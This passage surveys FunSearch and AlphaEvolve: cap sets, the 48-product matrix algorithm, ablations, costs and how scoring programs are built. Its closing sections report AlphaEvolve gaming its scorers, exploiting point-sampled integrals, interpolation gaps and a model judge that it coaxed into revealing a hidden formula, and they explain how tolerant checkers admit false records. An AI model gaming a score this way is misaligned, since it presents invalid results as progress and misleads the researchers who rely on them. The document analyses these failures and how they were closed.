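| 21 | 15 | 43,596 | 54,264 | 2.2200 |
| 24 | 17 | 237,984 | 346,104 | 2.2202 |

The total gain of 0.0022 is about three and a half times Tyrrell's but less than a third of Edel's in 2004. (*X-evolve* and later work have since raised the bound further.)

The last two sets are incomplete, and the largest has 69 percent of the words it could have. Tyrrell had conjectured that a complete set exists for every length and every number of nonzero digits. *Admissible sets do not exist for all parameters* (2024) disproves this and shows that, apart from a few simple families, only finitely many complete sets exist. Long words will therefore mostly require incomplete sets.

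### A symmetry that people noticed

FunSearch found the 792 words of length 12 without special help. The researchers read the program and saw that it treated the twelve positions as four groups of three, such as the first, fifth and ninth. Rotating the digits within a group did not change a word's priority. They ran FunSearch again to make the pattern clearer, this time with a tiny penalty for every high-priority word that the greedy procedure had to skip. The new function was longer but showed the groups more plainly. A symmetric priority function does not guarantee a symmetric set, because the greedy procedure skips some words, so they also checked the set itself and found that it had the same symmetry.

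They then guessed that larger symmetric sets exist and rewrote the fixed part of the program to build only those. Each word is split into groups of three digits, and including a word means including every word made by rotating the digits within its groups. If rotations count as the same, there are 11 kinds of triple, but only seven are usable. The triple 011, for example, fails because its rotations 011, 101 and 110 violate the condition on three words. A word of length 24 becomes eight symbols from an alphabet of seven, which cuts the number of possible words from 282 billion to 5.8 million, before any are excluded for their number of nonzero digits. One string of eight symbols can stand for as many as 2,187 full words. The sets of length 15, 21 and 24 came from this smaller search.

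Davis considers this exchange the most interesting part of the project and gives Ellenberg nearly all the credit for it. The exchange depended on readable output. If a neural network had produced the same 792 words, there would have been no code to inspect. The symmetry was also unlikely to turn up by chance, because fewer than 1 percent of the complete sets of length 12 have it. Three of the five runs found a complete set, and each of those three found a symmetric one.

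The researchers also compared FunSearch with a SAT solver, the kind of program Tyrrell had used. They ran 1,024 copies of the solver for at least 50 hours each. Even with Tyrrell's extra constraints, the solver found the complete set of length 11 but not the one of length 12, which FunSearch found unaided. For length 15, FunSearch also needed the symmetry, which the solver did not have in the comparison, so the solver's failure at that length does not show how much of FunSearch's advantage came from searching for programs.

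### What each part contributed, and the cost

To measure how much each component contributed, Romera-Paredes and colleagues repeated the search for the symmetric set of 3,003 words, changing one thing at a time. They ran each version five times.

| Version | Runs that found all 3,003 words |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2 |
| One earlier function in each prompt instead of two | 1 |
| A single island | 0 |
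| No separate priority function (the model writes code that lists all possible words in order, and the greedy procedure goes through that list) | 0 |
| No evolution (every prompt contains only the initial function) | 0 |
| StarCoder, a smaller open model, instead of Codey | 0 |
| Random changes to the code instead of a language model | 0 |

With so few runs, the difference between two and one means little, and the sizes of the sets are more informative. Removing the separate priority function or the evolution hurt the results most, while the single-island version still found large sets. StarCoder's sets also beat Tyrrell's bound. Random changes did much worse, and even after more than 50 million programs no run came within 240 words of the full set. Making random changes also took more manual work, because the researchers had to specify every kind of change in advance. Still, the random version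 did better than they had expected, which suggests that the greedy procedure and the evolutionary loop contribute substantially to the results.

The language model's advantage was greatest at the beginning. According to figures Davis obtained, the best run started 1,161 words short of the full set. It was 468 short after 840 calls to the model and 75 short after 88,548, but it found the last words only after 1,732,100 calls. Random changes needed more than a million programs to get within 800 words of the full set.

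A run of two million programs takes two days with 15 copies of StarCoder on graphics processors and five ordinary servers. The researchers estimate that it costs $800 to $1,400 and uses 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours of energy. All 15 of their runs on admissible sets beat the old bound, so one run would probably improve it. About one run in 35 reached the record in dimension 8. Other problems can cost far less. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), which used a public version of FunSearch, reports spending about $10 on calls to a language model and seeing no improvement from larger models.

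### Corners, noisy channels and bin packing

The corners problem is to find large sets of grid points that avoid a certain right-angled pattern of three points. As with cap sets, a suitable finite object gives a lower bound on a growth constant. FunSearch raised the bound from 3.391 to 3.421 in arithmetic modulo 2 and from 7 to 7.280 modulo 3.

The Shannon capacity of a channel measures how much information it can carry without error when the receiver may confuse some symbols. For a channel with 11 symbols arranged in a circle, where the receiver may confuse neighbors, FunSearch found 754 four-symbol messages that the receiver can always tell apart. The previous best was 748. Davis notes that this apparently did not improve any estimate of the capacity.

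In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time and each must immediately go into a bin of fixed size. A common rule, best fit, picks the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch evolved a different rule on simulated lists of 5,000 items, and the researchers tested it on a list of 100,000. The new rule used 0.03 percent more bins than a lower bound on the optimum, compared with 3.79 percent for best fit. FunSearch's rules typically choose the fullest bin only when the item fits tightly, and otherwise leave a larger space. This avoids small gaps that no later item is likely to fill.

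### Why search for programs?

In dimension 8 there are 6,561 vectors and therefore 2^6561 possible sets of vectors. Each added dimension triples the exponent, but a program that builds a good set need not get longer. The largest admissible set contains more than 200,000 words, while the priority function that generates it is about 20 lines long. Changing one line of a program can alter the priority of thousands of words at once, in a consistent pattern, whereas a change to a list affects one word, and most new words conflict with those already in a large admissible set.

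This helps only if good solutions follow a pattern. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that most problems people care about have a lot of structure, so their solutions have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can output them. They say FunSearch favors such solutions. According to a first-person account in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it was unclear beforehand whether even the optimal cap sets had short descriptions.

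There is some evidence that searching directly for the objects works less well. DeepMind's team had first tried reinforcement learning on the constructions themselves, but Alhussein Fawzi, who had also led the AlphaTensor work, told Davis that it did not scale to large problems. More recently, a direct search in *The Endless Exam* (2026), a collection of construction problems for testing AI models, found a cap set of 1,202 vectors in dimension 10 after ten minutes. That search was short, but using even a little structure gives a much larger set, since the product of the best cap sets in dimensions 6 and 4 has 112 × 20 = 2,240 vectors and requires no search.

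Davis rejects the appeal to Kolmogorov complexity. A program that tries every set of vectors and prints the largest cap set takes only about 40 lines, so the best cap set in any dimension already has a short description, but the program would never finish. The objection is correct under the formal definition, which ignores running time. However, FunSearch needs a solution that a short program can build quickly, and its 30-second limit rules out programs like this one. Davis also doubts that a preference for short code explains much of the success. The version that used random changes also searched for programs and did far worse, which supports this doubt. The language model seems to matter because it proposes the kind of code that people write, which often treats positions in a regular way.

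A short program that builds one object is not necessarily a general method. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* reports that programs evolved on fixed cases tend not to work well on further ones, although the bin-packing rule also worked on longer lists. This limitation matters little for the growth constant, because Edel's construction turns a single admissible set into a bound for all large dimensions.

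## AlphaEvolve: evolving whole programs, and the 48-product algorithm

In FunSearch, people write almost the whole program and a language model rewrites one short function in it. In AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, the model can rewrite a whole file, though never the scoring program. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices with 48 products. It works for ordinary and complex numbers, whereas AlphaTensor's method with 47 works only modulo 2. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program, which then found the 48-product method.

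### From one function to a whole file

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function of up to 10 to 20 lines | a whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time to score a candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialized chips |
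| Candidates per search | millions | thousands |
| Language model | small, with no benefit from larger ones | large, with further gains from better ones |
| Prompt | earlier programs only | earlier programs, scores, feedback and background |
| Scores to improve | one | one or several |

The user supplies a scoring program and a starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts of the code that may change. Each round then goes like this:

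1. AlphaEvolve draws several earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt with their scores. The prompt can also include their output, written instructions, equations or a research paper.
2. A language model proposes edits, each made up of a passage to find and a passage to put in its place. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplies many proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones.
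3. The scoring program tests the edited program on small, easy cases first, and goes on to harder ones only if the results are promising.
4. The new program enters the database with its scores. The database uses islands, as FunSearch does, together with a method that keeps the best program of each of several kinds.

Because a search needs only thousands of candidates, evaluating each one can take around 100 hours of computing time, spread over many machines. The instructions in the prompt can evolve too, in a separate database. Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing for several scores at once often improves the score they care about. They suggest this happens because programs that do well in different ways give the model more varied examples.

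Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, calls the drop from millions of candidates to thousands remarkable and would like to know what caused it. Davis doubts the entry about programming languages, having found no experiment in anything but Python. However, Novikov and colleagues describe one experiment in which AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit written in the hardware language Verilog, and another in which it sped up compiler-generated code.

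The user also has to choose whether to evolve the object itself, a function that builds it from scratch (as in FunSearch's cap-set work), or a search algorithm that looks for it within a time limit. Novikov and colleagues suspect that evolving a building function suits highly symmetric objects, because the function can be short, and that evolving a search algorithm suits the rest. For matrix multiplication, they evolved a search algorithm.

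### Evolving an optimizer

The starting program was a standard optimizer based on gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. To look for a 4 by 4 algorithm with 48 products, such an optimizer starts with 48 random triples of lists, 2,304 numbers in all. It adds up the 48 simple tensors the triples define and compares the sum with the matrix multiplication tensor in all 4,096 cells. The error is the sum of the squared differences. The optimizer uses calculus to find the small change to the numbers that reduces the error fastest, makes that change, and repeats the process. If the error reaches zero, the numbers form a correct multiplication algorithm.

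Unlike AlphaTensor's search, this one can use coefficients outside a fixed list, but it has its own difficulties. The error can stop falling while it is still well above zero. The coefficients can also grow without limit as the error approaches zero without reaching it. Even a good run ends with decimals that give only an approximately correct algorithm.

The scoring program rounds every number to the nearest integer or half-integer so that the final algorithm is exact. But rounding can make a correct solution wrong. Multiplying one list of a simple tensor by 2.5 and another by 0.4 leaves the tensor unchanged, so an optimizer can end up with 0.4 and 2.5 instead of 1 and 1. Rounding to halves gives 0.5 and 2.5, whose product is 1.25 instead of 1. The optimizer therefore has to find a solution whose numbers are already close to integers or half-integers, and the researchers asked for this in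 the prompt.

Each evolved optimizer ran on several matrix formats, from many random starting points. Its score was the smallest number of products it reached for each format, together with the fraction of starts that reached it. The fraction distinguishes between two optimizers that both reach, say, 49 products, and the more reliable one is a better program to edit next.

The program that found the 48-product algorithm was 15 successful edits away from the starting program. Novikov and colleagues print the combined changes.

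| Part of the optimizer | Starting program | After 15 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for each step | Adam, a standard rule | Adam with weight decay, which also shrinks every number slightly |
| Initial values | random, at a chosen scale | random, at a fifth of the chosen scale |
| After each step | no further change | random noise, some of which fades out during the run, and a limit on large values that tightens and loosens every 2,000 steps |
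| Error | squared difference from the target | the same, with noise in the target and some numbers randomly replaced, plus penalties for large numbers and for numbers that are not round |
| Settings to vary between runs | 2 | 13 |

The noise, the random replacements and the moving limit all disturb the search, which can free it when it is stuck. The penalty on numbers that are not round starts at zero and grows over the run, so the optimizer can first look for any solution and then move it toward one that is still correct after rounding.

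Engineers would recognize most of these techniques, but the printed changes do not show which ones mattered. Many of the new settings have ranges that start at zero, so individual runs could leave a technique almost switched off. The comments in the code are also unreliable. One describes the roundness penalty as favoring integers and multiples of one half, but for a real number the formula gives a larger penalty at 0.5 than at 0.3. The evolutionary loop selects programs by score, which a wrong comment does not lower.

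The people who set up the search also chose to use complex numbers, which have a real part and a multiple of i, the square root of −1. The lines that AlphaEvolve replaced already used them, and the 48-product algorithm, in the form the optimizer found, needs them. For some other formats, the researchers put more of their own ideas into the starting program and got better results, but the 4 by 4 algorithm came from the simple starting program.

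With FunSearch, people read the winning function and noticed a symmetry in the object it built. The evolved optimizer describes a way of searching and would look much the same whatever it found, so mathematicians had to study the 48 products themselves. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) showed that the algorithm is highly symmetric. A group of 32 symmetries of matrix multiplication generates all the products from two of them, with 16 coming from one and 32 from the other. The search algorithm had no built-in symmetry but found a very symmetric object, which is some evidence against choosing a method by the expected symmetry of the answer.

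### What each component contributed

Novikov and colleagues repeated the matrix multiplication search with one component of AlphaEvolve missing at a time.

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| No evolution | every prompt contained the same starting program |
| No context | the prompt gave no explicit background on the problem |
| Fixed instructions | the model did not improve its own prompts |
| One function | only the error function could evolve |
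| Small model only | a single small language model wrote all the edits |

The full system did better than every reduced version. On the problem of packing spheres around a central sphere, the researchers tested only the first two changes, and the full system again did better. They plotted an overall score against computing time and averaged three runs per version, which makes the comparison more reliable than one based on single runs. The overall score does not show how many products each version would have needed for 4 by 4 matrices.

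The version that evolves one function is the closest to FunSearch, and its weaker results suggest that evolving the whole file mattered here. This is plausible because the printed changes affect the initial values, the steps and the settings as well as the error. The result for the small model also differs from FunSearch, where larger models did not help. The model has a harder task in AlphaEvolve because it must make consistent changes in several places at once.

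### Fourteen improved formats

The researchers tested AlphaEvolve on 54 matrix formats. It matched the best known number of products in 38, lowered it in 14 and needed more in two. The last column of the table of improvements gives the exponent that results from using each algorithm repeatedly on blocks.

| Matrices | Previous best | AlphaEvolve | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 4 times 4 by 5 | 33 | 32 | 2.819 |
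| 2 by 4 times 4 by 7 | 46 | 45 | 2.837 |
| 2 by 4 times 4 by 8 | 52 | 51 | 2.836 |
| 2 by 5 times 5 by 6 | 48 | 47 | 2.821 |
| 3 by 4 times 4 by 6 | 56 | 54 | 2.798 |
| 3 by 4 times 4 by 7 | 66 | 63 | 2.805 |
| 3 by 4 times 4 by 8 | 75 | 74 | 2.829 |
| 3 by 5 times 5 by 6 | 70 | 68 | 2.813 |
| 3 by 5 times 5 by 7 | 82 | 80 | 2.825 |
| 4 by 4 times 4 by 4 | 49 | 48 | 2.792 |
| 4 by 4 times 4 by 5 | 62 | 61 | 2.814 |
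| 4 by 4 times 4 by 7 | 87 | 85 | 2.825 |
| 4 by 4 times 4 by 8 | 98 | 96 | 2.822 |
| 4 by 5 times 5 by 6 | 93 | 90 | 2.820 |

At least one of these 14 results follows from another. A 4 by 8 matrix is two 4 by 4 matrices side by side, so using the 48-product algorithm twice gives the record of 96. Kauers and Wood found the 90-product algorithm at about the same time by another method. The algorithms with 48, 63 and 96 products use complex numbers, and the others use only real numbers.

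AlphaEvolve did not improve on Laderman's 23 products for 3 by 3 matrices. It needed 108 products to multiply a 4 by 4 matrix by a 4 by 9 matrix, compared with the record of 104, and 156 products for 6 by 6 matrices, compared with the record of 153. Beyond 5 by 5 matrices, the evolved programs often ran out of memory when they worked from 1,000 random starts on a single chip.

### What one product fewer is worth

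With 48 products for 4 by 4 matrices, the exponent is log 48 / log 4, or about 2.7925, compared with 2.8074 for 49.

The saving builds up slowly. Each level of splitting multiplies the number of multiplications by 48/49, a reduction of about 2 percent. For 1024 × 1024 matrices, which take five levels, the total falls from 282 million to 255 million, a saving of nearly 10 percent, not counting any extra additions. Halving the total would take 34 levels and matrices with about 3 × 10^20 rows.

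Smirnov had already obtained a better exponent than 2.7925 from a small format. A method he published in 2013 multiplies a 3 by 3 matrix by a 3 by 6 matrix with 40 products, which gives 2.774. This is one of the 38 results that AlphaEvolve matched. Davis points out that the record for ω itself was already near 2.37, though the methods behind it are impractical. The 48-product algorithm set a new record for a famous matrix size but did not improve the record for ω.

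### "The first improvement, after 56 years"

Novikov and colleagues describe the 48-product algorithm as the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's algorithm "in this setting". Readers soon objected that methods for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices with fewer than 49 products had existed since the 1960s.

The oldest of these methods is Winograd's trick, from 1968. It computes two products for each row of the first matrix and two for each column of the second, which makes 16. Each of the 16 output entries then takes two more products, so the total is 16 + 32 = 48. Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970 for arithmetic where division by 2 is possible. If the task is only to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of numbers, both methods use no more products than AlphaEvolve's.

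But these methods assume that ab = ba, so they fail on blocks. A program that multiplies large matrices could use Waksman's method only at the last level of splitting, where the entries are ordinary numbers. This would save three of every 49 products at that level but leave the exponent at 2.8074. AlphaEvolve's algorithm can be repeated at every level, so it lowers the exponent.

Novikov and colleagues make this distinction themselves. Their main text refers to the rank, which excludes such formulas, and a footnote mentions the methods with fewer than 49 products. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement for a general audience, has no such footnote. It calls Strassen's algorithm the best previously known "in this setting" without explaining the setting. The claim is also true only if arithmetic modulo 2 is excluded, because AlphaTensor had already reached 47 products there.

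A possible earlier discovery, in a 2024 paper by I. E. Kaporin, is harder to dismiss. Its abstract claims essentially the same result, according to *number fields in fast matrix multiplication*, a question on MathOverflow, but the person asking could not get past the paywall to check whether the two are equivalent. Dumas and colleagues also mention in a footnote that someone had announced a similar result earlier, though they attribute the 48-product algorithm to AlphaEvolve. The catalogue of matrix multiplication algorithms at the University of Lille does the same, and Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* credits AlphaEvolve with the first such algorithm over the complex numbers. If Kaporin's method also works on blocks, AlphaEvolve was not the first to find such an algorithm, but its algorithm still improves on Strassen's.

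Davis raised a different objection, about the algorithm's use of complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers. Davis therefore estimates that, for real matrices, AlphaEvolve's algorithm needs between 50 multiplications, if only one of its products is complex, and 144, if all are. This doesn't affect the exponent, because the factor of three applies only to the multiplications of single numbers at the last level of recursion. In practice, though, it would cancel the gain, since the algorithm saves only 2 percent per level and would need more than 50 levels to make up for a factor of three.

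The objection held only until June 2025, when Dumas and colleagues found a change of basis that turns AlphaEvolve's algorithm into one with 48 products and only rational coefficients. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a version with smaller rounding errors.

### More than 50 other problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. In each, a better construction would improve a known bound. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of the problems and beat it in about 20 percent. In many of the problems where it matched the best known construction, that construction may already be optimal.

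| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve | Better means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size, in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | more |
| Side of the smallest hexagon that holds 12 hexagons of side 1 | 4.000 | 3.942 | less |
| Sums and differences of finite sets (lower bound on an exponent) | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | more |
| First autocorrelation inequality (upper bound on a constant) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | less |
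| An uncertainty inequality (upper bound on a constant) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | less |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (upper bound on a constant) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | less |

For many of these problems, the evolving program was again a search algorithm. Each program was given the best construction found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs were good at making large gains from a random start, and later ones at fine-tuning a construction that was already nearly optimal. The final construction therefore often came from a series of programs, so the last program alone is not a full account of how to build it.

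The sphere problem, known as the kissing problem, shows how such a result becomes a proof. Unit spheres that touch a central unit sphere do not overlap if the directions to their centers are at least 60 degrees apart. AlphaEvolve found 593 points with integer coordinates, none of them at the origin, such that the distance between any two is at least as great as the largest distance from the origin. In the triangle formed by the origin and any two of the points, no side is longer than the one opposite the origin. No angle is therefore larger than the one at the origin, so that angle is at least 60 degrees. Because the coordinates are integers, a computer can compare the squared distances exactly.

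Davis counts 13 problems with improved results, seven in elementary geometry, five in analysis and one in combinatorics. The range impressed Davis, who had wondered whether FunSearch would be useful beyond its first four problems and notes that DeepMind had regarded AlphaTensor as a dead end. The importance of the individual results is less clear. For the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 592 to 593, but the best upper bound is 868, so the extra sphere closes about 0.4 percent of the gap. Davis finds the two earlier papers that reached 592 more interesting, because one result came from a study of geometric symmetries and the other from extending a general optimization method.

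This judgment comes with the caveat that Davis is not a mathematician. The results also vary. The improvement for sums and differences of sets is substantial and came from a set of 54,265 numbers. For the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve only refined the coefficients in a formula people had already proposed. Novikov and colleagues take this as support for the earlier guess that the formula is nearly optimal.

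### How much human tuning?

AlphaEvolve has many settings, including the background in the prompt, the stages of testing and the choice of what evolves. Davis argues that finding the right settings may take a great deal of experience and experiment, and that nobody outside DeepMind could tell how well the system works without them. DeepMind had not published the human time, computing cost or number of attempts behind each result, or the statements of the problems on which AlphaEvolve failed to beat the record. Without this information, it is hard to judge what a success rate of 20 percent means for a new problem.

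Google DeepMind states that its researchers set up most of the experiments "in a matter of hours", but a later study by its own staff suggests that this leaves out much of the work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that in-house experts spent many months of significant effort learning how to pose problems so that AlphaEvolve could make progress on them. For the kissing problem, people found that asking directly for a set of points worked less well than a search with a time limit, in which the points and the search program improved together. An experiment may take hours to set up once somebody knows such things, so the two accounts are compatible, but the months of learning are also part of the work. Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, who suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve set records, had also advised on how to pose them.

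DeepMind has since tried to pass this knowledge on. Bäuerle and colleagues built an assistant that helps users turn a problem into a starting program and a scoring program, with the experts' lessons written into its instructions. In internal tests, users' descriptions were sometimes wrong, and so were the assistant's first versions. Eleven outside mathematicians then used the system for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each. With a lot of trial and error, they found new results in their own fields, and they have published several papers.

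Outsiders have also built their own versions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up study, lists three similar open-source systems that appeared after AlphaEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems. The comparison used DeepMind's reported scores rather than runs with equal computing budgets, and CodeEvolve's developers knew which scores they had to reach. Still, it shows that some of AlphaEvolve's results do not depend on DeepMind's private code or its staff's choice of settings.

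## The scoring program: exact checks, loopholes and a study of 67 problems

AlphaEvolve's language model cannot change the scoring program, which determines which candidates survive. The user usually writes that program, so the results depend heavily on how well the user translates the mathematical problem into a test.

### From a candidate program to a number

The scoring program runs a candidate program within a time limit and computes a numerical score for the object the candidate produces. For a construction such as a cap set, a computer can check the object without knowing how the candidate found it.

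A rule such as FunSearch's for bin packing is harder to score because the result depends on the test lists. A program with information about those lists could do well on them without being a good rule. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards against this. Its language model agents run their own experiments between evaluations but are never shown the test cases. When a candidate program crashes, the agent is told the error's type and location, but not the full error text or anything the program printed, which could leak information about the hidden data. The protection is incomplete because the operating system does not isolate candidates from the rest of the computer.

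An error in the scoring program does more damage in a search than in a single test. If the program overrates one candidate in 10,000, a person who tries ten will probably never notice, but a search that tries many thousands and keeps the highest-scoring ones will probably find an overrated one. The search then puts that candidate into later prompts, and the language model writes variations on it.

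### Two discs in a square

A small packing problem shows how this can happen. The task is to find the largest radius r at which two equal discs fit into a unit square without overlapping. The best arrangement puts them in opposite corners, with centers at (r, r) and (1 − r, 1 − r). The distance between the centers is √2(1 − 2r), which must be at least 2r, so r is at most 1/(2 + √2), or about 0.29289.

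Computers usually round numbers, so a strict test may reject discs that just touch. Scoring programs therefore often allow a small tolerance. If the program accepts centers at least 2r − 0.001 apart, a radius of 0.2931 passes, because the centers are 0.5852 apart and 2r is 0.5862. The discs overlap, and the score beats the true maximum by 0.0002. This would look like a real record, since AlphaEvolve's improvement on Erdős's minimum overlap problem was only 0.000003. The error also grows with the number of shapes. With the same tolerance between neighbors, a row of 100 unit squares could be 0.099 shorter than is possible.

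Subtracting a penalty for overlap does not always solve the problem. If the score is the radius minus the overlapping area, the penalty for the discs of radius 0.2931 is only about 0.00002, a ninth of the gain in radius. A heavier penalty reduces the overlap in the best-scoring arrangement but never removes it, because the area of a thin overlap between discs shrinks faster than the gain in radius.

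An exact check avoids these errors. The centers' coordinates, 0.2931 and 0.7069, are fractions, so a computer can compare squared distances without rounding. The squared distance between the centers is 0.34246088, which is less than the square of 2r, 0.34363044, so the arrangement fails. With a radius of 0.2926, the same centers give a valid packing, though a slightly worse one than the best. A search can therefore use an approximate score as a guide, as long as the final claim rests on an object that passes the exact check.

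For explicit objects, such a check can replace a formal proof. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) tests AI systems on hard mathematical problems this way, using deterministic programs to check every answer.

### A study of 67 problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, published in November 2025, gives the most detailed account of how scoring works in practice. In it, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner describe applying AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. For most, the goal is to find the best possible value of some quantity, and an explicit example proves a bound on it from one side. Some already had known solutions, so the researchers could test whether AlphaEvolve would rediscover them.

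AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 23 of the 67 problems, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The study itself gives no overall tally. The improvements were small, according to the magazine, and some of the matched results could not have been improved because the problem was already solved. In one of the improvements, AlphaEvolve packed 11 unit cubes into a cube of side 2.895, where the previous best was 2.912.

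The study is unusually informative because the researchers set out to report every problem they tried, even briefly. Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models are achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Gómez-Serrano said that an expert in the relevant field might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but that the team took a day or two for each, without being experts in many of the fields.

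Most of the searches for a single object used what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, in which AlphaEvolve evolves a search program, as it did for matrix multiplication. In generalizer mode, the evolved program must build a good object for every size, and its score is an average over many sizes.

This average does not ensure that a program works well on sizes that were not scored, as a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows. The task is to place rectangular tiles on a 2025 by 2025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. An easy construction takes 4,048 tiles, and the minimum is 2,112. The researchers asked for a method that works for every grid size but scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares, such as 2025 = 45². AlphaEvolve found programs that are optimal for all perfect squares. On other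 sizes, the program whose results they plotted was optimal for only some.

Good scores on many sizes also do not show that a pattern holds for all sizes, which requires a proof. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for sets of N numbers, modulo a prime of about N², that have few distinct sums and few distinct products. The standard construction keeps both counts to about N^1.5, and AlphaEvolve got slightly below that for primes near a billion. The scores were correct, but after closer analysis the researchers concluded that the advantage came from the small size of the sets and would disappear as N grows. In the terms of *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026), passing a test supports only the claim that a candidate meets the stated constraints.

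### Guiding scores in the study

For many of the problems, the score that guided the search was only an approximation.

| Problem | Score that guided the search | What certifies the result |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | total overlap between the spheres | exact comparison of distances between points with integer coordinates |
| An uncertainty inequality | a fast calculation with rounding errors | a slower calculation with exact fractions |
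| Largest solid that can pass two corners in a three-dimensional corridor | volume of the solid left after cutting away everything that hits the walls | a cautious count of the cells that stay inside throughout |
| Seven equal, infinitely long cylinders that all touch each other | how far each pair of axes is from the correct distance | a proof that an exact solution lies nearby |
| Spherical designs | an error that is zero only for an exact design | a proof of the same kind |

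In the corridor problem, the researchers estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's solid at 1.84 but can guarantee only 1.81. The best earlier candidate had an estimated volume of 1.77, so the new solid appears to be larger even if its volume is only 1.81.

The results on spherical designs are less certain. A spherical design is a finite set of points on a sphere such that every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. For degree 19 on the ordinary sphere, AlphaEvolve found a set of 198 points, fewer than in any design on record. The researchers accepted sets with an error below 10^−8. An error that small does not prove that an exact design exists nearby, and they left that proof to future work. For the seven cylinders, other mathematicians had already proved that an exact arrangement exists. AlphaEvolve found an approximate one in two hours,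 with an error of about 10^−23.

An exact check also does not show whether the record used for comparison is the best known. For the uncertainty inequality, Novikov and colleagues listed 0.3521 as a record, but the later study cites a 2019 paper that had already reached 0.32831. Using that paper's formula, AlphaEvolve got down to 0.3216, but other mathematicians had already announced 0.3102.

### Loopholes and how the researchers closed them

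Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve scored highly by exploiting flaws in the setup instead of solving the problem. They describe individual cases but do not measure how often this happened.

AlphaEvolve exploited a loophole in the scoring program on the first problem the researchers tried, which asks how large a certain integral of a function can be. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and the scoring program estimated the integrals from the function's values at a limited number of points. A function that behaves differently between those points can therefore get a badly wrong score. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions whose scores were impossibly high. The researchers say that if they tried again, they would allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width. That restriction had worked on similar problems, and the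 integral of a step function is a finite sum that a computer can evaluate exactly.

In another case, the individual measurements were correct, but the scoring program combined them wrongly. The problem is to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a large network, given the share of its pairs that are connected. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, each giving one point on a plot of triangle share against connection share. The scoring program joined neighboring points with straight lines and gave higher scores for smaller areas under those lines.

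But the true curve bulges upward between certain points, so a straight line joining them can pass below it. A network with half of its pairs connected need not contain any triangles. With two thirds connected, at least 2/9 of all triples must be triangles. Halfway between these two points, the straight line gives 0.111, while the true minimum is 0.119. AlphaEvolve chose its points to exploit these gaps, and the total area was smaller than is possible.

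The researchers replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold for every network. Removing connections never adds triangles, so each point gives a horizontal bound to its left. Adding connections raises the share of triangles by at most three times the increase in the share of connections, so each point also gives a line of slope 3 to its right. With only the two networks above, the bound at the halfway point is 0.222. This is far too high but still a valid upper bound, and adding more networks lowers it. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve. It had been told only to produce 100 lists of numbers, not what the problem was, so exploiting the loophole had required no understanding of the mathematics.

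The researchers could recognize both errors because the scores exceeded limits that mathematicians had already proved. An open problem may have no proven limit close to the record, so a false improvement could pass as a real one.

The researchers anticipated some other loopholes. One problem asks for a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. Placing some vertices almost on top of each other makes distances nearly equal, so the scoring program fixed the polygon's overall size and divided each vertex's error by the square of the shortest side. In the cylinder problem, a solution could exploit rounding errors by using nearly parallel cylinders, so the researchers required all contacts to lie within a cube of side 100.

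The most elaborate exploits occurred in two artificial games where a language model was part of the scoring. In one, the evolved program had to identify a hidden function and could pay to ask simple questions of a model that had been given the answer. AlphaEvolve found questions that made the model reply with the function's formula. The researchers then restricted replies to "yes" or "no" and counted anything else as "yes". This stopped the exploit, but the cheap model they used still often gave wrong answers.

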